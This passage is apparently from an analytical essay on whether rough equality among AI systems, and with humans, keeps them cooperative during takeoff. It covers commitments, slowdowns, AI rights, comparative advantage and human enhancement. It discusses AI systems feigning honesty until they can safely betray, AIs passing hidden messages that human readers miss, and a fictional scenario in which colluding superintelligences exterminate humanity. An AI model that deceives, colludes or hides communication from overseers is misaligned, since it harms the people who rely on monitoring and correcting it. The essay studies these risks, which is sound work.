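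Cooperation during a temporary period of rough equality is poor evidence of lasting norms. Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be honest or to be waiting for the period to end, and that either kind of system would keep every promise until then. After a million kept promises, the observer should still think the chance of honesty is 50 percent. The number of dealings matters a lot for whether agents can form a norm, but it doesn't help identify their motive for following it.

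Patient agents might betray each other early if they all knew when rough equality would end. Each would expect betrayal in the last round, so nobody would have a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But if there is only a 2 percent chance each month that rough equality ends, next month still has a weight of up to 0.98, enough to sustain cooperation in most of the earlier examples. Uncertainty about takeoff could keep purely self-interested systems honest for years and make them look as though they had values.

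More revealing evidence would come from cases where a system already gains from betrayal, such as a leading system's dealings with partners that have fallen behind. If two leaders kept their agreements with each other but broke those with weaker developers once they no longer needed them, this would suggest that they kept agreements because of the other side's power. Developers could also test systems at the end of a game or when the systems believe nobody is watching, though a capable system may recognize the test. Claude Opus 4.6 was willing to cooperate in a final round, which is mildly encouraging, but Gemini 3 Pro refused.

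Sincere intentions can change too. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, and say it arises because a country's leaders get replaced and because people may come to want more power as it comes within reach. Frequent replacement of AI systems adds to the problem, because a system's good conduct gives its partners no assurance about its successor.

### Commitments that survive a shift in power

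The obvious way for a country to make a promise believable is to arrange to lose something if it breaks it. States often do this by making promises in public, which puts their reputation at stake. Patell and Guest think this would probably not be enough for a country with a decisive advantage, because other countries could no longer do much to punish it and its own voters might not mind if it broke a promise to an adversary. A country could also put valuable assets into escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. This penalty wouldn't depend on how voters or other countries reacted, but the assets would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, and a country that AI had made enormously richer might hardly miss a sum that seems vast today.

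A stronger approach would be for a country to remove the option by building AI systems that can't help crush other countries, or that refuse to even when their operators order it. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. Developers could start by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave. Delaney also likes the idea of an AI that won't help its own country disempower others.

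Nobody yet knows how to make such a refusal fully reliable, and an operator with access to a model's parameters can often remove it with a little further training. Other countries would have to verify that the known systems followed this rule and that no secret systems existed. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking much of the country's computing power. A system that followed the rule perfectly could still invent technologies that humans then used for conquest. Each generation of systems would also have to refuse to help build a successor that was not guaranteed to follow the rule. A method that could preserve the rule through every later generation could preserve a badly chosen rule just as well.

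AI systems may eventually have better options among themselves. DiGiovanni suggests that they could write strong norms of impartial bargaining into specifications that others can audit. They could also make conditional commitments, such as "I will accept an equal split if your procedure would accept one too", which protect an agent from being exploited for its good faith. However, his model assumes that commitments are fully credible, and credibility is the hardest part for a system about to outgrow its partners. Tools for verifying commitments also help only if they arrive while the weaker side can still insist on them, and the research that produces them may also end the rough equality.

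An imperfect guarantee can still be useful. A rival that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or that expects to catch up later, needs much less reassurance than one facing certain and permanent defeat. In the bargaining model, a commitment prevents war if it reduces the rival's expected loss to less than the cost of fighting. The commitment could preserve some of what the agents agreed to while they were equals, although it wouldn't make them equals again.

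### Slowing down and sharing strength

The rising side can also limit its own growth, and Fearon notes that it may gain by doing so because this can avert an attack. He also notes that, by custom, European powers that won territory often let their rivals make compensating gains elsewhere. In the worked example, the rising power gets 1.6 if its rival attacks now. If it spreads its growth over twenty years and offers its rival just enough to keep the peace, it gets 3.6. An AI developer might compensate rivals by sharing techniques or giving them access to its models or chips. Goldstein similarly proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting how far AI systems may improve other AI systems.

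The effect of a pause on equality between developers depends on who pauses. Suppose capability doubles every four months and the leader is four months ahead, which makes it twice as capable as the follower. If only the leader stops for two months, its advantage falls to a factor of 1.4. If only the follower stops, perhaps because it is more careful, the advantage rises to 2.8. If both stop, the advantage stays at 2, but they have two more months to negotiate and inspect each other's systems.

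A lasting slowdown might not reduce the leader's advantage. If the doubling time rises to eight months and the follower remains four months behind, the advantage falls to a factor of 1.4. But by Kokotajlo's later reasoning, a lead that consists of secret ideas would also take longer to close, so the follower might then be eight months behind and still have half the leader's capability. To narrow the gap, the leader would have to slow down more than the follower or share some of what it knows.

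What a developer stops doing also matters. A company that delays a release but keeps training stronger models widens the hidden gap between its internal systems and everyone else's and deprives rivals of a model they could have studied. A company that stops training but continues its research may save up improvements and apply them all when it resumes. This could turn a gradual shift in power into a sudden, more dangerous one. An agreement meant to preserve equality would therefore have to cover internal systems and set a pace for resuming as well as a date for stopping.

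Public calls for a slowdown do less by themselves, because they are easy to make and a leader that intends to pull ahead would be glad to see others act on them. A pledge to slow down if others do is more useful, since no developer has to slow down alone, but each has to know what the others are doing. Outside inspectors with access to unreleased models could supply some of this information and would also make a hidden lead harder to build. Delaney warns that openness can backfire, because a country that learns how far behind it is may become more afraid. This risk seems worth taking early, while the gaps are small and the news is less likely to frighten anyone.

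Developers that don't join an agreement to slow down keep advancing. If two leaders slow down and a third developer catches up, a world of two peers may become a world of three, and each gains another partner and possible ally. If the third developer then overtakes them, the agreement has only changed who dominates. To prevent this, the leaders would have to be willing to speed up again or stop the third developer by other means, and to say so in advance.

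The leader usually loses the most by slowing down, and the worked example suggests it should do so only if its rivals could otherwise attack it. Companies can't normally attack each other in that way, so a company that is pulling ahead and fears nothing worse than losing customers may see no reason to wait for the others. It might have a reason if a government could seize its data centers or a foreign state could sabotage them.

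## Whether humans remain among the peers

In a slow takeoff, AI systems can have peers without humans being among them. An agreement that keeps rival AI systems level with each other does little for people unless those systems also have reason to take people into account.

Suppose people produce 90 percent of world output and five equal AI systems produce the other 10 percent. If human output stays the same and each system's output doubles every year, the human share falls to 22 percent after five years and to less than 1 percent after ten. The five systems remain equal throughout and could keep trading, building reputations and punishing cheats among themselves. Over the same decade, people would go from being the systems' most important partners to hardly mattering, even if nobody attacked them.

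In a fast takeoff with a lone winner, the winning system usually has neither AI nor human peers. But a system without AI rivals may still depend on people, as the AI in Sotala's example does, and they remain its peers until it can replace them. That could take longer than the takeoff, since a system that becomes superintelligent in three weeks still has to build robots. People's position would be fragile, though, because they would have to know that the system depended on them and be willing to withhold their help together, and the system could pay some of them to build the robots or deceive them into doing it.

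In the intermediate cases, a lot depends on when humans stop being rough equals of AI systems. If AI systems develop their norms while they still need human workers and customers, those norms will probably cover humans to some extent and may continue to do so afterward. If the norms form later, they will protect humans only if rules humans had no part in making happen to cover them.

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, illustrates how AI systems might treat each other as peers and leave humans out. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each have a superintelligence and a large arsenal by 2029. The two governments reach a peace agreement with the help of their AI systems, but the agreement is a compromise between the systems, whose goals differ from those of the people they advise. A joint system called Consensus-1 inherits both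 sets of goals. In 2030, when the robot economy no longer needs people and has started to spread into the areas they still control, Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Each superintelligence was strong enough to make the other bargain, but humans were too weak to make either of them do so. *AI 2027* presents this as one of many possible futures, and because the treaty is fictional, it isn't evidence of what real systems would do.

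In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two rival companies are only a month behind the leader. According to a reader on LessWrong, its treaty lets one AI system use up to 25 percent of the resources of space and another up to 50 percent. The rest goes through arrangements that involve humans, such as companies that mine asteroids and sell the products to people. So a deal between AI systems needn't leave people with nothing, and even a small part of space would be far more than humanity has now. But a superintelligence's robot police enforce this treaty, and people could do nothing if the police stopped protecting their share.

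### Too slow to take part

If a committee meets once a week, an AI system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person does the equivalent of almost two years of human thinking between meetings. AI agents could agree on a norm, find a flaw in it and replace it before the committee had heard of it.

Slowness can also weaken punishment. In the earlier repeated game, a cheated player stopped cooperating in the very next round. Suppose humans instead need k rounds to notice that an AI system has cheated them and to respond. The system gets T in each of those rounds and P afterward, so cooperating is at least as good for it only when

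w^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs from the first example, the right side is 0.5. The left side is the weight the system gives to the moment when the response arrives, so delay alone doesn't have to be a problem. Courts often punish fraud years later, and this deters people who expect to be within the court's reach when the verdict comes.

Humans have limited time to deter an AI system that expects to outgrow their power. If the system has a 2 percent chance each day of becoming too strong to punish, they have to respond to cheating within 34 days, or within six days if the chance is 10 percent. A faster takeoff therefore leaves people less time to discover cheating, and human investigations are unlikely to speed up to match.

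Humans may never notice when AI systems pass hidden messages to one another. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes a study by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI system had damaging inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose. Asked about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers did not understand this as a warning, but another AI system did and based its recommendation on it. People can use AI systems to look for hidden messages, but they then depend on those systems to report any they find.

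### Losing economic value and the means to resist

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system making a sudden grab for power. Companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over this work, institutions will lose much of their reason to look after people, and voting and consumer choice may weaken as well.

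Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, a country whose government lives mainly on income from a natural resource such as oil. A government that relies on taxing wages has to keep its citizens healthy and educated enough to work, whereas one with a large oil field can neglect them. A government that got most of its revenue from data centers might treat its citizens in much the same way.

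Citizens would still have the vote, but governments have respected voters partly because people could also strike or revolt. People without jobs can't stop production by striking. Dictators have sometimes fallen because their soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that this check would disappear once AI systems replaced the soldiers.

These losses can reinforce each other. People who earn little have less money to influence politics, and a legislature that hears mostly from AI-run companies may pass laws that further reduce people's role in the economy. Human influence on culture could also shrink as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch. None of this requires one AI system to be much stronger than the others, so it could happen even in a slow takeoff with many developers, where the argument from peers is most likely to hold.

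Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in these accounts always make things worse, although people have often resisted technologies and changed their course. People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička thinks the biggest disruptions may come from social conflict provoked by the expectation of very powerful AI, possibly before such AI exists.

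This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but resistance helps only if it comes early enough. In the example with five AI systems, people still produce 53 percent of all output after three years, but only about 7 percent after seven. A general strike could halt the economy in the third year but would cause only minor disruption in the seventh. Unfortunately, many more people would probably see the need for a strike in the seventh year, because until then cheaper goods and better medicine might persuade them that things were going well.

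### Arvan's argument about justice

Arvan reaches a similar worry by asking what kind of moral agent an AI system could be. An AI that followed moral rules without understanding them as people do might behave monstrously. For example, if its rule was to satisfy all human preferences except those that cause severe distress, it might free every prisoner and would have tried to stop the Allies from fighting the Nazis. An AI that understood morality but lacked human selfishness might become a zealot who sacrifices people for the greater good. People also disagree about what a morally better human would be like. The remaining option, an AI with a human-like moral psychology, would share human temptations, and Arvan thinks it would plausibly be a person with rights.

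He calls the resulting difficulty the *New Control Problem*, which is how to ensure that neither humans nor human-like AI systems gain unjust control over the other.

1. Agents with a human-like psychology often act unjustly when they can get away with it, so they need incentives to be just.
2. Those incentives exist only in the circumstances of justice that Hume and Rawls described, where nobody can dominate the rest.
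3. Human-like AI systems would probably be far better than people at predicting and manipulating behavior, and they could move around the world electronically.
4. So it may be impossible to give both sides an incentive to respect even minimal justice, such as freedom from slavery or extermination.

The argument also applies when humans are the more powerful side. If people protect themselves with a kill switch, they can harm the AI systems without fear of retaliation, and Arvan expects them to abuse this power. Programming the systems so that they couldn't object would only make the abuse harder to see. He grants that human societies are deeply unjust even though they roughly satisfy the circumstances of justice. But tyrants have tended to fall eventually, he argues, because no human is vastly more capable than all the others.

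Arvan's theory of moral thinking is close to the argument from peers. He believes people learn to be fair because they care about their uncertain futures and know that others resent unfair treatment. An agent with nothing to fear from anyone's resentment would lack this reason to learn fairness.

People who believe that training can give AI systems a lasting concern for others will reject the first step. Arvan supports it with psychological evidence that genuine moral integrity is rare, but that evidence is about humans, and developers might be able to build something less selfish. He replies that correcting human failings risks producing zealots. This seems hasty, because many dispositions lie between ordinary selfishness and fanaticism, and many people are unusually kind without being dangerous. The argument is stronger against the hope that copying human psychology would be enough by itself.

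Arvan considers capping the intelligence of AI systems, confining them, or keeping them under mass surveillance. Any of these measures might preserve the circumstances of justice, but he doubts that people have the right to impose them if the systems are persons.

### Trade under comparative advantage

Under the standard economic principle of *comparative advantage*, the weaker side could still be worth dealing with, because two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 1,000 reports or do 10 repairs, while a person can write one report or do one repair. The AI gives up 100 reports for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one. If the AI instead gives the person 50 reports to do a repair, it comes out 50 reports ahead, and the person gets 50 reports for an hour that would otherwise have produced one. If the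 AI gets better at writing reports, it can offer even more for each repair.

This reasoning assumes that the AI's time is scarce. If running another copy with a repair robot costs only two reports per repair, no AI will pay a person more than two. People also need land and energy, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid them for both. Suppose the land and energy that keep a person alive would earn an AI 20 reports an hour. A person who earns two an hour can't pay for them, and an AI that could seize them would gain 20 and give up at most two. Similarly, owners got rid of most horses after engines arrived because a horse's work, though still useful, was no longer worth its feed.

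Because of comparative advantage, parties who keep what they own can usually gain by trading with each other. But comparative advantage doesn't explain why a much stronger party would let a weaker one keep anything. It can make people useful to AI systems for a while, but it doesn't make them equals. Once people's work is worth less than the resources they use, they need law or goodwill to protect them.

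This protection needs no preparation, because people already sell their work. How long it lasts depends on how soon robots and extra copies of AI systems become cheap. In a fast takeoff, it might last as long as it takes to build the robots. In a slow one, people might have years to invest their wages in land, power stations and AI companies. Those who did could live on the income even if nobody needed their work, as long as the law still protected them.

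### Contract and property rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law protect the property of AI systems as well. They start from a model in which humans and an AI with conflicting goals each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

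An earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that giving AI systems a right not to suffer needless harm, as many animals have, would do little to keep the peace between them and humans. *Beyond Control*, a summary of the argument, explains that humans could abandon such a burdensome promise as soon as they felt threatened, and that even a slight change in the balance of power could end the peace. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. In a commentary for LawAI, they point out that the law already gives such rights to corporations and states. With these rights, an AI could sell its services and keep what it earned. Humans and AI systems would make many small deals, and each side would have a reason to want the next one.

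Salib and Goldstein's payoffs can illustrate how much trade peace requires. Suppose trade raises each side's payoff from mutual peace by 3,000, to 6,000. Attacking a side that holds back still brings 5,000, so holding back is now better if the other side does too. But a side that holds back while the other attacks still gets nothing, so each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If trade adds only 1,500, attacking is again better whatever the other side does. The law can make valuable trade possible, but it can't make human work valuable. The model is also about moderately powerful AI systems, which humans could still attack with some chance of success.

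A much stronger system might accept these rights and later ignore the duties that come with them. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a similar social contract, under which AI systems would own their parameters and the computers they run on. Part of its reply to this objection is that AI systems would also want the contract for protection against each other. Foresight Institute, which would like AI systems to join human institutions, similarly argues that anyone who is a small player among many benefits from a framework that restrains them all.

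The argument from peers, applied to law, gives AI systems a good reason to want courts and property rules, but less reason to include humans. Weaker AI systems might object if stronger ones took humans' property, because their own could be taken next. This would protect humans if there were no obvious place to draw the line between those who keep their property and those who lose it. But humans are easy to tell apart from AI systems, so a rule that protected only AI systems might not worry the weaker ones much.

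Another worry is that rights for AI systems would make it illegal to switch them off, and humans would lose one of their few means of punishment. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict and courts balance them. A right to due process could still allow people to shut down a dangerous system. It might also make systems more willing to cooperate, because people could no longer delete them at will. But a hearing takes time, and people may have only days to stop a fast-growing system. The law could let them switch the system off first and hold the hearing afterward, just as police can arrest a suspect before a trial.

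Property rights would also let AI systems grow rich legally. If they begin with 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows 20 percent a year while human wealth grows 5 percent, they will own more than people do after about 34 years. They could then outbid people for land and energy through ordinary purchases, as Kulveit worries. Taxes or limits on what AI systems may own could slow this, but would also give the systems less reason to support the arrangement.

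These rights would rely on law instead of equality, and the law would depend on whoever was strong enough to enforce it. Legislatures and courts normally need years to establish such rights, so in a fast takeoff the rights would help only if they were already in place. A slow takeoff might give legislatures and courts enough time, but they would have to act while AI systems were capable enough to be worth trading with and still weak enough to need human courts.

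### Aligned AI systems as allies

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If there is only one system, humanity would have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If there are many, about a tenth of them would share those values, which is one reason Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several systems to one. They add that people might have some influence even over unaligned systems by joining coalitions, as small countries do in international politics.

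If each system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 percent with ten systems and over 99 percent with fifty. But developers who use similar training methods may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where either every system is aligned or none is, there is still only a 10 percent chance that any is aligned, and people gain nothing from having many systems.

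Even if a tenth of the systems are aligned, they need enough strength to influence the others. With a tenth of all strength, they could decide a contest between two evenly matched blocs and ask the bloc they joined to protect humans in return. They would have little influence if the other nine tenths agreed to exclude people. If the systems divided resources in proportion to strength, humans could do extremely well, since a tenth of an economy 1,000 times the size of today's would be 100 times today's output.

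Looking after people would also slow the aligned systems' growth. At the growth rates in the earlier example of a generous system, their share would fall from 10 percent to about 1 percent in five centuries, or in about 42 years if a year's growth took a month.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see the main danger as a long and pointless war between superintelligences, in which humanity could become a "civilian casualty". Aligned systems could avoid defeat in such a war and still fail to keep people alive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that if persistent conflict is likely enough, gambling on a single system might be safer.

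This proposal replaces equality with loyal representatives. The aligned systems would have peers, but the people they represented would not be among those peers, just as a child with a good guardian is not the equal of the guardian's business partners. It also assumes that developers can align at least some systems without using the argument from peers, because systems that became moral only through dealing with each other would have no particular reason to represent humans. And a system that its developer has aligned may serve that developer rather than humanity.

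In a fast takeoff, developers may get only one attempt, and their chance of success is fixed when the takeoff begins. A slow takeoff gives them several generations of systems in which to find mistakes, but they would still have to produce enough aligned systems before an unaligned system became stronger than all the others combined.

### Enhancing humans

Millidge would like people to take part in AI society rather than just observe it. He suggests better brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine, so that people might share thoughts with AI systems without first putting them into words. He thinks this is feasible partly because brains and artificial neural networks represent the world in somewhat similar ways. Such enhancement could make people equal to AI systems again, which trade, law or loyal representatives would not do.

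Keeping up with AI through human enhancement would be hard. If AI capability doubles every year, an enhancement that makes people ten times as capable offsets a little over three years of AI progress. If it doubles every four months, the same enhancement offsets about 13 months, and if it doubles every week, 23 days. Arvan expects attempts to keep pace to start an arms race between humans and AI systems, much like those between rival countries. AI systems would also have an advantage because developers can copy an improved model onto thousands of machines in a day, while every person needs a separate operation.

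A faster connection between a brain and a computer doesn't speed up the brain. The computer could do most of the thinking, but then it's unclear whether the person has become a peer or is only approving the computer's decisions. Enhancement would also reach some people long before others. The first to get it might become the peers of AI systems and have less and less in common with everyone else.

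Testing a brain implant and producing it for billions of people would probably take decades at the present pace. A fast takeoff would leave no time for this unless an already dominant AI system chose to provide the implants, and people would then owe their new strength to its goodwill. In a slow takeoff, AI could speed up the research, but researchers would still have to follow trial participants for several years to see how the implants affected them.

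Some people therefore want to make the takeoff longer. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo's team, describes a verified deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the two countries would spend the intervening decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Larsen, who spoke about the plan in Axios' *First look* (2026), wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

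A decade would be long enough to write laws and to train and test several generations of AI systems, though perhaps not to give everyone a brain implant. But the extra time alone wouldn't protect the value of human work. Rodriguez and Cox describe economic growth under the plan as "roughly doubling every year". If this means output doubles each year, the economy would be about 1,000 times larger after ten years, and people who worked as they do now would produce about a tenth of a percent of it. To keep any economic influence, they would have to own a large part of the rest, and they could insist on this much more effectively at the start of the decade than at the end.
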